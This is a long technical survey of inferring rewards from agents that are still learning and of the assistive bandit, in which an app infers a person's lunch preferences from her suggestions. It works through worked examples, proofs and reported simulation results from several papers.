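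Write Δₜ for the change in the policy. The observer looks for the weights that make the predicted changes match the actual ones as closely as possible, which means minimising the sum of ‖Δₜ − αₜMₜω‖² over all the updates. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives the usual least-squares answer:

ω = (Σₜ αₜ² MₜᵀMₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ αₜ MₜᵀΔₜ)

The method requires inverting the matrix in the first bracket. When that matrix is singular or close to singular, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights so that the problem still has a single solution.

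Suppose Ana has two places to eat and chooses the noodle bar over the bakery with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Her expected reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between the two. If she starts at θ = 0, then p = 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25. With a step size of 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, her next θ is 0.05, so she now chooses noodles 51.2% of the time. Although her behaviour has hardly changed, the observer can recover the reward difference from this one update by dividing 0.05 by 0.25 to get 0.2.

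If the observer doesn't know the step size, it can't distinguish a gap of 0.2 with a step of 1 from a gap of 0.1 with a step of 2. It can still recover the weights up to a common scale if it assumes the step size stays the same.

In practice an observer sees only behaviour, not θ. Ramponi and colleagues' full method, LOGEL, takes a batch of trajectories (records of states and actions) from each successive policy. It first finds the θ that best fits each batch, which is called behavioural cloning. It then estimates the matrices from the same data and alternates between solving for the step sizes and the weights until both stop changing. The observer needs to know the features, the general form of the policy and which trajectories came from which policy.

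Cloning takes a lot of data. To detect Ana's change from 50% to 51.2%, an observer has to measure each percentage precisely. Even a standard error of 0.6 percentage points takes 6,400 lunches under a fixed policy. A program can run the same policy thousands of times before it updates, but a person may change her mind after every lunch.

Ramponi and colleagues prove an error bound for the case where the observer knows the policy's parameters and estimates only the matrices. One part of the bound shrinks as the observer sees more updates, but the other shrinks only with more trajectories from each policy, so a long history of updates can't fully make up for poor data about each one. For the full method, they prove a bound for a single update by a learner whose policy is linear with Gaussian noise. This error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories.

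They first tested the method on a small grid with five kinds of area, which had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knew the policy parameters. It recovered the weights from a single update when it had enough trajectories, and from several updates when it had only five trajectories per policy. In theory, some of the error remains however many updates the observer sees, but it made no visible difference in this test.

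In a second grid test, the observer also had to estimate the policies. It watched four learning algorithms, only one of which used LOGEL's type of gradient update, and recovered the weights for all four. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL on two of the others. The fourth learner made the soft policy improvements that their method assumes.

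The hardest tests used two simulated bodies, a hopping leg and a reaching arm. LOGEL found a useful reward function for both, though a new learner trained on the arm's reward function improved more slowly. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the leg. The comparison slightly favoured LOGEL, which received a short list of relevant features, such as the distance to the goal, while the other method had to fit a neural network. Ramponi and colleagues also used only updates 10 to 20, because the first updates, when behaviour changes most, were too noisy.

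*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of data for each policy. If the learner takes small steps, neighbouring policies are almost the same, so the observer groups several consecutive trajectories and clones one policy from each group. It uses the differences between successive cloned policies to train a neural network that predicts the reward, so nobody has to choose features. The observer sees only states and actions, but it has to know the learner's step size and that the learner uses a gradient rule called REINFORCE.

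A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared distance between the cloned policy and the true one is at most

4γ(B − 1)d/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2d²(B − 1)²

where d is the largest difference between neighbouring policies, T is the length of a trajectory, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets how often the bound may fail. The middle term falls as the bundle grows and the other two rise. With the values from their experiment, γ = 0.999 and B = 15, the first term is about 56,000 × d. The squared distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if neighbouring policies differ by less than about 0.00002. It also applies to the cloned policy and gives no guarantee about the reward function.

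In the test, the learner produced 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one corner. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. This is a weak test of the inferred reward function, since many reward functions lead to the same path across a grid. When the observer cloned the policies with a neural network twice as wide as the learner's, the average fell to 46.9. More encouragingly, the rough shape of the reward function was visible from the first 750 trajectories, long before learning had ended.

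### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan's method for tasks with states is closer to the inverse bandit. Their observer simulates the learner under each candidate reward function. After every demonstration, it calculates the reward the learner would have received under that candidate, updates the simulated learner and checks how well the simulation predicts the next demonstration. This avoids the sum over hidden histories, because the observer sees what happened and only the value the learner puts on it is unknown. The observer must know the learning rule and the learner's initial estimates.

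Their machine with an apple button and a banana button shows when watching someone learn works better than watching an expert. Suppose the person values her favourite fruit at 1 and the other at −1, and follows the exponential rule with a temperature of 0.5. She starts out valuing both buttons at 0. If the apple button gives her an apple, she then values that button at 1 if she prefers apples and −1 if she prefers bananas, so she presses it again with probability 0.88 or 0.12 respectively. A second press gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that she prefers apples. These odds are the same however often the machine swaps the fruit.

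An expert's choices depend on how often the buttons give the wrong fruit. If the apple button gives a banana 40% of the time, it is worth 0.2 to an apple-lover and −0.2 to a banana-lover, and two presses of it give odds of only 5 to 1 that the expert is an apple-lover. If it gives a banana 10% of the time, two presses give odds of about 600 to 1.

Giles and Chan then compared simulated learners and experts on larger problems. For a problem with four states and three actions, they constructed four reward functions under which an expert would behave identically. An observer who watched 500 expert demonstrations could not tell which function was the right one, but an observer who watched a learner became almost certain, as long as the learner's choices were not too random.

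This is consistent with the formula for two successive policies, where the learner reveals no more than the expert, because that formula assumes a different kind of learner. A learner who makes soft policy improvements re-evaluates every action at each step, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. Giles and Chan's learners start with an estimate of 0 for everything and update only what they have tried. If every lunch were worth 100 more, the first place such a learner tried would seem much better than the other, which she would still estimate at 0, so she would see no reason to try it. How she explores therefore depends on the overall level of her rewards, which an expert's choices can't reveal.

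On the five-by-five grid, the learner revealed more than the expert when choices were more random (a temperature of 0.5) and less when they were less random (a temperature of 0.1). Giles and Chan also generated random problems with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate reward functions. In these problems, each demonstration by the learner contained less information than one by the expert, but 200 learner demonstrations together contained more than 200 expert ones, and in most cases the learner was ahead within the first 30. They explain that the expert repeatedly gives a very informative answer to one question, what the best behaviour is, while the learner gives less informative answers to many different questions.

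Their observer also worked when its model of learning was somewhat wrong. They varied a setting, λ, that controls how much a learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own estimates of them. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, compared with 4% for a random guess. When the assumed and true values were most mismatched, the observer did about as badly as one that ignored learning. All of these learners belonged to the same family, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person learns in a quite different way.

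### How little can the observer assume?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learning rule. They begin by assuming only that the learner is consistent. The observer can then do well by guessing each day that the learner's choice from the day before is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses gives a total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's. In tasks with states, the observer guesses the learner's last choice in the same state, and the extra regret is at most the number of states. This method copies the learner and identifies only her favourite action in each situation.

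They prove that consistency alone can't reveal more. If a learner happens to eat noodles every day from the start, her behaviour is as ambiguous as an expert's. She has no regret whether bread is worth much less than noodles or exactly the same. Any estimate is therefore wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however long we watch.

This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues. A learner who follows the upper-confidence-bound rule would never ignore the bakery from the first day, and an observer who knows the rule can infer the reward from how she explores. Knowing only that she will eventually do well isn't enough to make that inference.

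Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner who follows the exponential rule at a fixed temperature, with estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option, treats these shares as the choice probabilities of a finished learner, and solves for the rewards. Suppose Ana chooses at random for her first 100 lunches and then picks noodles 88% of the time, with a temperature of 0.1. After 1,000 lunches, her overall share of noodles is 84.2%, and the observer infers a reward gap of 0.167. After 10,000, her share is 87.6% and the inferred gap is 0.196, close to the true gap of 0.2. This method is closer to observing someone after learning than during it, because the observer doesn't model Ana's learning and just waits until her early choices have little effect on the shares.

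If the learner's errors add up to no more than about √T over T rounds, the observer's average error also falls to zero, at a rate of roughly √(log T / T). The observer must know the temperature and can recover the rewards only up to a constant. The error bound grows in proportion as the rarest choice gets rarer. At a very low temperature, Ana would hardly ever go to the bakery, so the observer would have very few visits to count.

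A learner like this also never becomes consistent. At a temperature of 0.1, she keeps eating at the bakery 12% of the time and loses an average of 0.024 in reward per day indefinitely. The observer uses these continuing mistakes to infer how much worse the bakery is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential rule describes an inability to choose perfectly and is not a model of learning or exploration.

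They left several questions open when they published in May 2026. They conjecture that an observer can also predict this learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than √T. Their proofs assume that the same choice always brings the same reward, and they don't know whether the results carry over to rewards that vary, as Ana's lunches do. They also ask what an observer could gain by acting through the person, as the robot does in the assistive bandit, instead of only watching her.

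## How does the assistive bandit work, and when can the robot help?

A robot can change what a learner learns, while an observer can only watch. Suppose Ana now orders lunch through an app. Each morning she says whether she would like to eat from the noodle bar or the bakery, and the app orders from one of them, not necessarily the one she named. She eats whatever arrives and knows whether she enjoyed it, but the app never finds out. This is a two-armed version of Chan and colleagues' assistive multi-armed bandit.

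### One round of the model

Neither the person nor the robot knows the arms' average rewards at the start. Round t has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, hₜ. She can base her suggestion on every arm the robot has pulled and every reward she has received: a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁.
2. The robot pulls an arm, aₜ. It can base its choice on all of her suggestions, including the latest, and on its own earlier pulls: h₁, a₁, …, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, hₜ.
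3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward rₜ.

Only the arms that the robot pulls count towards regret. In the model, there is no penalty for overriding a suggestion, and Ana never gets annoyed with the app.

The app chooses what to order, so Ana can find out how much she likes noodles only if it orders them. The app can then learn this only from changes in her suggestions after she has eaten them. Every order therefore also affects how much the app can learn from her later suggestions.

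Ana could remedy this by rating her lunches, but a designer can't count on users to give ratings. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), who study a similar problem in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, explain that platforms can easily record what people click on, but very few users report how much they liked it.

The robot can always do as well as the person would alone by pulling whichever arm she suggests. When the person is still learning, the pair can't do better than a single player who sees the rewards, because everything the robot knows about the rewards comes from her suggestions. The logarithmic lower bound on regret in an ordinary bandit therefore applies to the pair too, and the robot can only help people who learn less well than they could.

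The best robot for a given person can be very complicated. Chan (2017), who introduced an earlier version of the model in an undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the robot has to track what the person currently believes as well as what she likes. If the app has ordered 25 lunches from each place, Ana may have enjoyed anywhere from 0 to 25 at each, which makes 26 × 26 = 676 possible records, and the app needs a probability for each record. Choosing the best strategies for the person and the robot together is harder still, and would take an algorithm whose running time grows doubly exponentially. If the person's learning rule is fixed and known, the problem reduces to a standard one, in which a single decision-maker plans around facts it can't observe.

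Chan and colleagues' first theoretical results concern much simpler robots, which do little more than count suggestions.

### Helping someone who already knows

If the man who has eaten in the same town for twenty years is noisily optimal, a robot can help him by pulling whichever arm he has suggested most often so far. We call this the counting robot.

Let f* be the probability that he suggests the best arm and fᵢ the probability that he suggests an inferior arm i. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret, added up over any number of rounds, is at most

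Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the inferior arms.

The proof uses the best arm's lead over arm i, which is how many more times the human has suggested the best arm than arm i. Each round, the lead grows by one with probability f*, shrinks by one with probability fᵢ and otherwise stays the same. The robot can pull arm i in round t only if the lead is zero or negative. The probability of this is at most e^(−ct), where c = (√f* − √fᵢ)², by a Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a long run of independent events is to stray far from its average. These probabilities sum to less than 1/c over all rounds, so arm i adds at most its gap divided by c to the expected regret.

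Suppose there are four places to eat, the best is better than each of the others by 0.3, and ε = 0.1. The man suggests the best place with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. Then c = (0.962 − 0.158)² ≈ 0.646. Over his whole life, he loses at most 0.3/0.646 ≈ 0.46 enjoyable lunches to the robot's mistaken choices of each inferior place, and at most about 1.4 to all three. If the robot followed every suggestion instead, he would lose 0.0225 a day to his own slips, and the total would pass 1.4 after 62 days.

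The bound is finite even for a very careless person. With ε = 0.9, he suggests the best place 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time, and the bound rises to about 98. The robot needs more suggestions to identify the place he suggests most often, but it eventually stops making mistakes.

In an ordinary bandit, regret never stops growing. Its lower bound is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds roughly the same amount again. A bandit player learns about an arm only by pulling it, so she must keep going back to arms that look bad in case she has misjudged them. The counting robot doesn't have to explore, because whichever arm it pulls, it gets a new suggestion every round from someone who has already done the exploring.

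### Helping a learner by exploring for her

Ana hasn't done the exploring. If her own strategy is consistent, meaning that her average regret would fall to zero if she were alone, the robot can follow her suggestions and the pair will be consistent too. Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes this in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that restates these results. The harder case is a learner whose own strategy isn't consistent.

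Chan and colleagues show that a robot can help such a learner if she is noisily greedy, meaning she suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. She may make random slips, and she doesn't have to explore. The robot sets aside infinitely many rounds in advance for trying each arm, but these rounds become rarer over time. In all the remaining rounds, it pulls the arm she has suggested most often.

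For example, the app could set aside days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between noodles and the bakery on those days, starting with noodles. Over 10,000 days, the 50 scheduled bakery lunches would lower Ana's average daily reward by 0.001, and this average loss keeps shrinking as more days pass.

In the proof, the robot never stops trying each arm, so the person's averages approach the true rewards, however unlucky she was at first. From some point on, the best arm has the highest average, and she suggests it most often. Her correct suggestions eventually outnumber her earlier mistakes, and the robot then pulls the best arm in every round except those set aside for trying each arm. Those rounds become rarer, so the average regret falls to zero.

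This robot makes up for the learner's lack of exploration and keeps her random slips from determining what she has for lunch. It needs very little information about her, because the same schedule works for any noisily greedy person, whatever her ε and preferences. Hadfield-Menell describes this as a relatively robust way to help, but adds that the pair may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best arm.

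Ana could have a long wait. Suppose she starts with bad noodle lunches and the app orders from the bakery every day it hasn't set aside. After 400 working days, more than a year and a half, she has had only ten scheduled noodle lunches, and there is still a 4.7% chance she enjoyed fewer than half of them. After 10,000 days, the chance is about 0.1%.

The robot is also slow to respond when she changes her mind, because old suggestions count as much as new ones. If she suggests the bakery 95% of the time for 200 days and then noodles 95% of the time, the two counts will take about another 200 days to even out. More frequent trials would speed up her learning but use up more lunches.

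### Where counting suggestions goes wrong

Chan and colleagues prove that the counting robot also makes the pair consistent when the human is still learning, provided that she suggests the best arm most often. Once the best arm has a permanent lead in the count, the robot pulls only that arm and the regret per round is zero. But a learner's suggestions depend on which arms the robot has pulled, so she has to meet this condition while the robot is choosing, even if she already meets it when choosing for herself.

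Chan and colleagues pair the counting robot with a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average, to show how the condition can fail. They use a "1½-arm bandit", in which the person already knows the average reward of one arm but not the other. Ana was in this position earlier, when she knew the bakery was worth 0.5 but had never tried the noodle bar, which was worth 0.7. Suppose she suggests noodles first, and the lunch is bad. If she has suggested both places equally often, the app follows her latest suggestion.

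| Lunch | Ana suggests | Suggestions so far, noodles to bakery | The app orders | Ana's noodle average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noodles | 1 to 0 | Noodles | 0 |
| 2 | Bakery | 1 to 1 | Bakery | 0 |
| 3 | Bakery | 1 to 2 | Bakery | 0 |
| 100 | Bakery | 1 to 99 | Bakery | 0 |

From the second lunch on, Ana always suggests the bakery because her noodle average is 0, and that average stays at 0 because the app orders only from the bakery. Each suggestion adds to the bakery's lead, so the pair loses 0.2 a round forever.

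In the general proof, once the person suggests the known arm and the robot pulls it in the same round, both will do so in every later round. This happens with a probability greater than zero, so the expected regret per round never falls to zero. In Ana's case, the first noodle lunch is bad 30% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 a round.

The counting robot didn't cause this mistake. If a greedy Ana chose for herself, the probability that she would end up at the bakery for good is about 43%, as calculated earlier. With the robot, it is about 33%. If she has had several good noodle lunches before the bad ones outnumber them, noodles are still ahead in the count when she changes her mind, so the robot keeps ordering them for a while, and sometimes her average recovers in time. In this example, the robot fails to repair most of a learner's mistakes, but it doesn't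 make things worse.

The exploring robot does repair them. Suppose it uses the schedule above and Ana's noodle lunch on day 1 is bad. She suggests the bakery until day 9, when the app orders noodles anyway. If she enjoys them, her noodle average rises to 0.5, level with the bakery, and she starts suggesting noodles again on day 10. The count is then eight to one in favour of the bakery, so noodles don't take the lead until day 17, when the app starts ordering them regularly. If the lunch on day 9 is bad too, she gets another chance on day 25, and the schedule always includes a later one.

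A small change to the example does make the counting robot harmful. Suppose Ana is greedy nine times in ten and otherwise picks a place at random. On her own, she would keep trying noodles by accident, discover that they were better and end up losing only 0.01 a day. With the counting robot, her random suggestions of noodles almost never lead to a noodle lunch, because the app treats them as slips. If her first noodle lunch is bad, there is an 86% chance that the app will never order noodles again. Overall, she gets stuck at the bakery in at least a quarter of cases, and the average loss is at least 0.05 a day, five times what it would be without help. The robot suppresses the noise in her suggestions, which is right for an expert, but Ana needs that noise to find out what she likes. In simulations, Chan and colleagues also found that a robot did more harm than good when it mistook such a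 learner for a noisily optimal person.

### How often do greedy learners get stuck?

One bad bowl of noodles can cause a permanent mistake, and Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that the problem is much more general. They study a series of customers who each read all the earlier reviews and then choose one of two products, without exploring for anyone else's benefit. If every customer picks the product with the better average in those reviews, the series behaves exactly like a single greedy learner. For any pair of products with different average rewards, there is a fixed probability that almost everyone ends up with the worse one, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. With the best bandit strategies, it grows only logarithmically.

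Customers can still fail even if there are many early reviews, or if they are moderately optimistic and treat a product with few reviews as better than its average rating. Failure becomes less likely as optimism grows, but it disappears only if optimism keeps increasing with the logarithm of the number of customers. Pessimistic customers, however pessimistic, are about as likely to fail as customers who go by the averages. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes that a positive probability of failure is typical in bandits with a limited set of separate options.

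Banihashem and colleagues also find that a small share of strongly optimistic customers can protect the others, because their purchases produce reviews that everyone can use. The exploring robot relies on the same effect. It needs to schedule only a few noodle lunches, because Ana remembers them on all the other days.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that greedy learners can come close to the best possible regret when there are a great many options. In a city with hundreds of good lunch places, Ana could leave each one that disappointed her and would soon find another that was nearly as good as the best. She would be exploring without meaning to, and a robot could do little to help.

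### Experience first, evidence second

The robot should sometimes let the person gain experience before it infers anything from her choices. The tea-or-coffee example in Chan's thesis, which Hadfield-Menell repeats, shows why, though it uses a slightly different version of the model. Each morning a robot can make tea, make coffee or leave the choice to the person. One drink is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. If she makes the drink herself, the effort reduces her reward by 0.1.

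If she knows what she likes, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and then make it every day. If she doesn't know, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that repeats it for ever gives her an average reward of 0.5 a day. She would do better without the robot, because she needs only one drink to learn which she prefers, and after that she would get 0.9 a day. The best robot makes a drink at random on the first day and leaves the choice to her on the second. By then she knows what she likes, so her choice reveals her favourite, and from the third day the robot can make it and give her the full 1 a day.

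The right amount of experience depends on how she learns. Suppose she starts out expecting both drinks to be worth −1 and always chooses the one with the higher estimate. Even a drink worth 0 is better than she expected, so she sticks with whichever she tries first and has a 50% chance of drinking the wrong one for ever. One drink from the robot no longer helps, because she would carry on with that one. The robot has to make both drinks before it lets her choose. Chan trained a neural network to play the robot's part with this person, and it learned to make both drinks first.

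Yao and colleagues turn the same idea into a method for recommender systems, in which the system recommends items and a person accepts or rejects them. She keeps an estimate and a margin of error for each item. She rejects a recommendation only if another item is clearly better, meaning that the bottom of that item's range is at least as high as the top of the recommended item's range. The system observes her choices but not how much she enjoys the items she accepts.

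In the method's first phase, the system recommends one item until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, and starts again when she has rejected them all. It doesn't drop anything permanently in this phase, because an early rejection may reflect a few unlucky experiences. In the second phase, it always recommends the remaining item she has accepted least often and drops that item if she rejects it, until only one item is left, which is its answer.

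The first phase takes many recommendations. If δ is the probability of a wrong answer that the designer will tolerate, the method needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. A system that observed the rewards would need a number proportional only to log(1/δ). Cutting the probability of error from 10% to 1% takes about twice as much data if the system observes rewards, and about ten times as much if it observes only acceptances and rejections. The extra recommendations are needed entirely to give the person enough experience. Once she has it, learning from her acceptances and rejections is about as quick as learning from the rewards.

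Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with 20 items. With δ = 0.1, it found the best item in all 1,000 trials, after an average of 2,113 recommendations. A system that recommended items at random for the same length of time found it in 23% of trials. A leading method that treats acceptances as ordinary rewards with fixed probabilities took 3,107 recommendations and found the best item in 96.6% of trials. With δ = 0.01, the leading method was faster (3,223 recommendations against 4,017) but was right only 94.7% of the time, short of the 99% target. It made mistakes because it relied on what users did before they had much experience. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) studies a user who also learns about an item by trying similar ones, so the system has to consider which kinds of item she has experienced.

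### When the person's judgement is biased

In all these examples, a learner with enough experience knows what is best for her. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) considers a person whose experience misleads her. She feels losses more strongly than gains and gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes, as people do according to cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks. More experience wouldn't correct this bias, so a robot that counts her suggestions would copy it.

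After each round, their robot also sees what kind of outcome occurred, such as a cold lunch or an excellent one, but not how much she values it. The robot looks for values that would explain her past suggestions, given the bias, and then chooses the arm that would be best for someone with those values and no bias. Koller and colleagues told the robot exactly how strong the bias was.

The experiment consisted of 300 simulations of 300 rounds for each of two problems. In the first, the riskier arm was better. The biased person earned 82.0 on her own and 84.1 with the robot, while an unbiased learner earned 100.4. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). In the second problem, the safer arm was better, so her caution helped. She earned 161.4 on her own, more than the unbiased learner's 155.9, and the robot reduced this to 159.2, a small but statistically significant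 loss. In both problems, the robot moved her results towards those of an unbiased learner, who still has to explore and can do worse than someone whose bias happens to favour the better arm.

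## What makes a learner easy or hard to help?

Chan and colleagues show that being better at finding good lunches on her own does not always mean Ana will do better with the app. The app needs suggestions from which it can work out how her lunches went, and Ana can supply those even if she is bad at deciding where to eat.

### A poor learner who hides nothing

Suppose Ana plays win-stay-lose-shift. On her own, she eats at the bakery 37.5% of the time, however long she lives in the town. As a result, she misses an average of 0.075 enjoyable lunches a day, or about 19 in a working year of 250 days.

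Suppose she now has the app. Her next choice still shows how the last lunch went, as in the ten-lunch record, but that lunch is now the one the app ordered. If there are more than two places, she picks at random among the others after a bad lunch, but any change still means that the lunch was bad. The app therefore gets the result of every lunch before it orders the next one. It has the same information as a player in an ordinary bandit, so it can use any bandit strategy, including the best one.

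Chan and colleagues show (Proposition 5) that when each arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 or 0, some robot can reduce a win-stay-lose-shift person's regret to the lowest that any bandit player could achieve.

To do this, the app has to stop treating her suggestions as requests and use them as evidence of how the last lunch went. Suppose it has ordered noodles 12 times, with 9 good lunches, and the bakery 8 times, with 4 good ones. The next noodle lunch is bad, so Ana suggests the bakery. This is bad advice, but it lets the app infer that the noodle lunch was bad. The app updates the noodle bar's record to 9 out of 13, or 69%, which is still well ahead of the bakery's 50%, so it may well order noodles again.

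The result depends on generous assumptions. The app has to have a correct model of Ana's rule, and she has to follow that rule without mistakes. If a lunch could also be mediocre, her choice to stay or switch would no longer distinguish all the possible outcomes. She also has to tolerate an app that often ignores her.

A learner can be easy to help even if her rule for choosing isn't sensible. Chan and colleagues point out that a person could suggest one fixed arm after a reward and another after none. Suppose Ana says "bakery" after any good lunch and "noodle bar" after any bad one, wherever she ate it. If she followed her own suggestions, she would eat at the bakery 58% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But an app that knows her rule can tell from each suggestion whether her last lunch was good, so it can still do as well as the best bandit player.

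### How much the suggestions have to reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If each of N places is equally likely to be the best, it takes log₂ N bits to identify the best one: 1 bit for two places, 2 bits for four and 4 bits for sixteen. The mutual information between the best place and Ana's suggestions is the average amount by which the suggestions reduce this uncertainty. If a man who knows his tastes names the better of two places 95% of the time, one suggestion from him gives 0.71 bits. A newcomer's first suggestion gives no information, because she hasn't eaten anywhere yet.

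Proposition 6 gives a minimum. Suppose that in some round the robot pulls a wrong arm with a probability of at most f. The suggestions up to then must have provided at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects errors with missing information. Someone who has seen all the suggestions can find the best arm in two steps. They first ask whether the robot's choice is right, and the answer gives at most 1 bit. If the choice is wrong, which happens with probability at most f, they must then find the best of the other N − 1 arms, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. So the suggestions leave at most 1 + f log₂(N − 1) bits of uncertainty, and they must have provided the rest of the original log₂ N bits. Replacing N − 1 with N gives the simpler formula.

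For a robot that is wrong 10% of the time, the numbers are as follows.

| Arms | Bits needed to identify the best arm | Minimum from Proposition 6 | Minimum without the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.14 |

With two arms, the proposition rules nothing out, whatever the value of f, because mutual information is never negative. Most of the slack comes from allowing a full bit for whether the robot is right. If the robot is wrong only 10% of the time, the answer carries just 0.47 bits, and using that figure gives the last column. Ana's suggestions about two places must therefore provide about half a bit, but Proposition 6 is too loose to show this.

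The suggestions must also contain at least as much information about the person's past pulls and rewards (Corollary 7). Ana learns which place is best only from her lunches, so her suggestions can't reveal more about the best place than about those lunches. She is hard to help if she has little experience or if her suggestions hardly reflect it. The app can give her more experience by ordering from different places, but in this model it can't change how she turns that experience into suggestions.

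Chan and colleagues argue that a robot can't achieve logarithmic regret if it always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best. It may not try the other arms often enough for the person to learn about them and pass on what she learns to the robot.

### What the trained robots achieved

Proposition 6 sets a necessary condition, but a robot might still fail to use the information it gets. Chan and colleagues therefore tested robots in simulation, with four arms and 50 rounds. They drew each arm's success rate at random between 0 and 1. The best of four such arms succeeds 80% of the time on average, so a person who always chose it would earn 40, and one who picked at random would earn 25.

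The experiment used the same five learning rules as the inference test with five choices, plus a noisily optimal person for comparison. The robot was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier rounds. In each round, it received its own previous pull and the person's latest suggestion, and produced a probability for each arm. A separate network was trained to help each kind of person through policy optimisation, which involves playing many simulated games and adjusting the network to make choices that led to more reward more likely. The training program had access to the rewards, but the network never received them. Training ran for 100 updates of 5,000 games each, and the results are averages over 100,000 test games.

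With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift person had a regret of 3.5. The best learner without help, who followed the Gittins index, had 3.2. The robot had raised the win-stay-lose-shift person's reward by 3.75, so her regret without help must have been about 7.3. Proposition 5 shows that a perfect robot would have lowered her regret to the optimum, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the approximate training.

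The robots also helped the other three suboptimal learners. The gain was 2.43 for the upper-credible-limit learner, 2.13 for the ε-greedy learner and 0.60 for the one who used Thompson sampling. The Gittins learner, who was the best on her own, did slightly worse with a robot, losing 0.71 and ending with a regret of about 3.9. This must be a failure of training too, since a robot that copied her suggestions would have done as well as she did alone. The win-stay-lose-shift learner had more than twice her regret when both worked alone, but did better than her once both had robots.

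To test the link with information, Chan and colleagues measured how many bits the suggestions in the first five rounds provided about the best arm. They added less random versions of the ε-greedy and Thompson sampling learners. This information had a correlation of −0.82 with assisted regret, so learners whose suggestions revealed more tended to have less regret. Most of the dozen or so learners were variants of only two rules, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with a dozen unrelated rules. But within both families, less random learners were easier to help.

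Randomness makes a learner harder to help because it weakens the link between the last lunch and the next suggestion. Suppose Ana plays win-stay-lose-shift but says the opposite of what she means one time in ten. A bakery lunch is as likely to be good as bad, so her next suggestion would provide 1 bit of information about it if she made no errors. The errors reduce this to 0.53 bits, so the app needs roughly twice as many lunches to learn the same amount.

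### Helping with the wrong model of learning

So far each robot had trained with the kind of person it was helping. Chan and colleagues then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows how much the person gained or lost compared with choosing alone.

| How the person actually chooses | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper-credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
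|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

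The biggest loss in the table, 3.95, comes from treating an ε-greedy learner as noisily optimal. An ε-greedy learner and a noisily optimal person are easy to confuse because they pick at random equally often and otherwise choose what they think is best. But the ε-greedy learner needs her random picks to find out what she likes, as the counting robot showed.

The opposite mistake, treating someone who already knows what she wants as a learner, does much less harm. A noisily optimal person still gained 0.24 from a robot that treated her as an ε-greedy learner, and more than 1.1 from three of the other robots trained on learners. Only the robot trained with the Gittins learner made her worse off. A designer who can't tell whether a user already knows what she wants would therefore lose less, in most of these cases, by assuming that she is still learning.

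It isn't enough to assume that she learns in some way or other, though. There are 20 combinations in which the robot correctly assumed that the person was learning but had the wrong rule, and in only 9 of them did she gain anything. Nothing but the correct rule helped the ε-greedy learner. In 4 of the 20, the robot did worse than one that assumed noisy optimality:

- the win-stay-lose-shift person, treated as a Gittins learner (−2.21 against −1.97);
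- the Thompson sampling learner, treated as a Gittins learner (−1.53 against −0.19);
- the upper-credible-limit learner, treated as a win-stay-lose-shift person (−1.19 against 1.28);
- the upper-credible-limit learner, treated as a Gittins learner (0.74 against 1.28).

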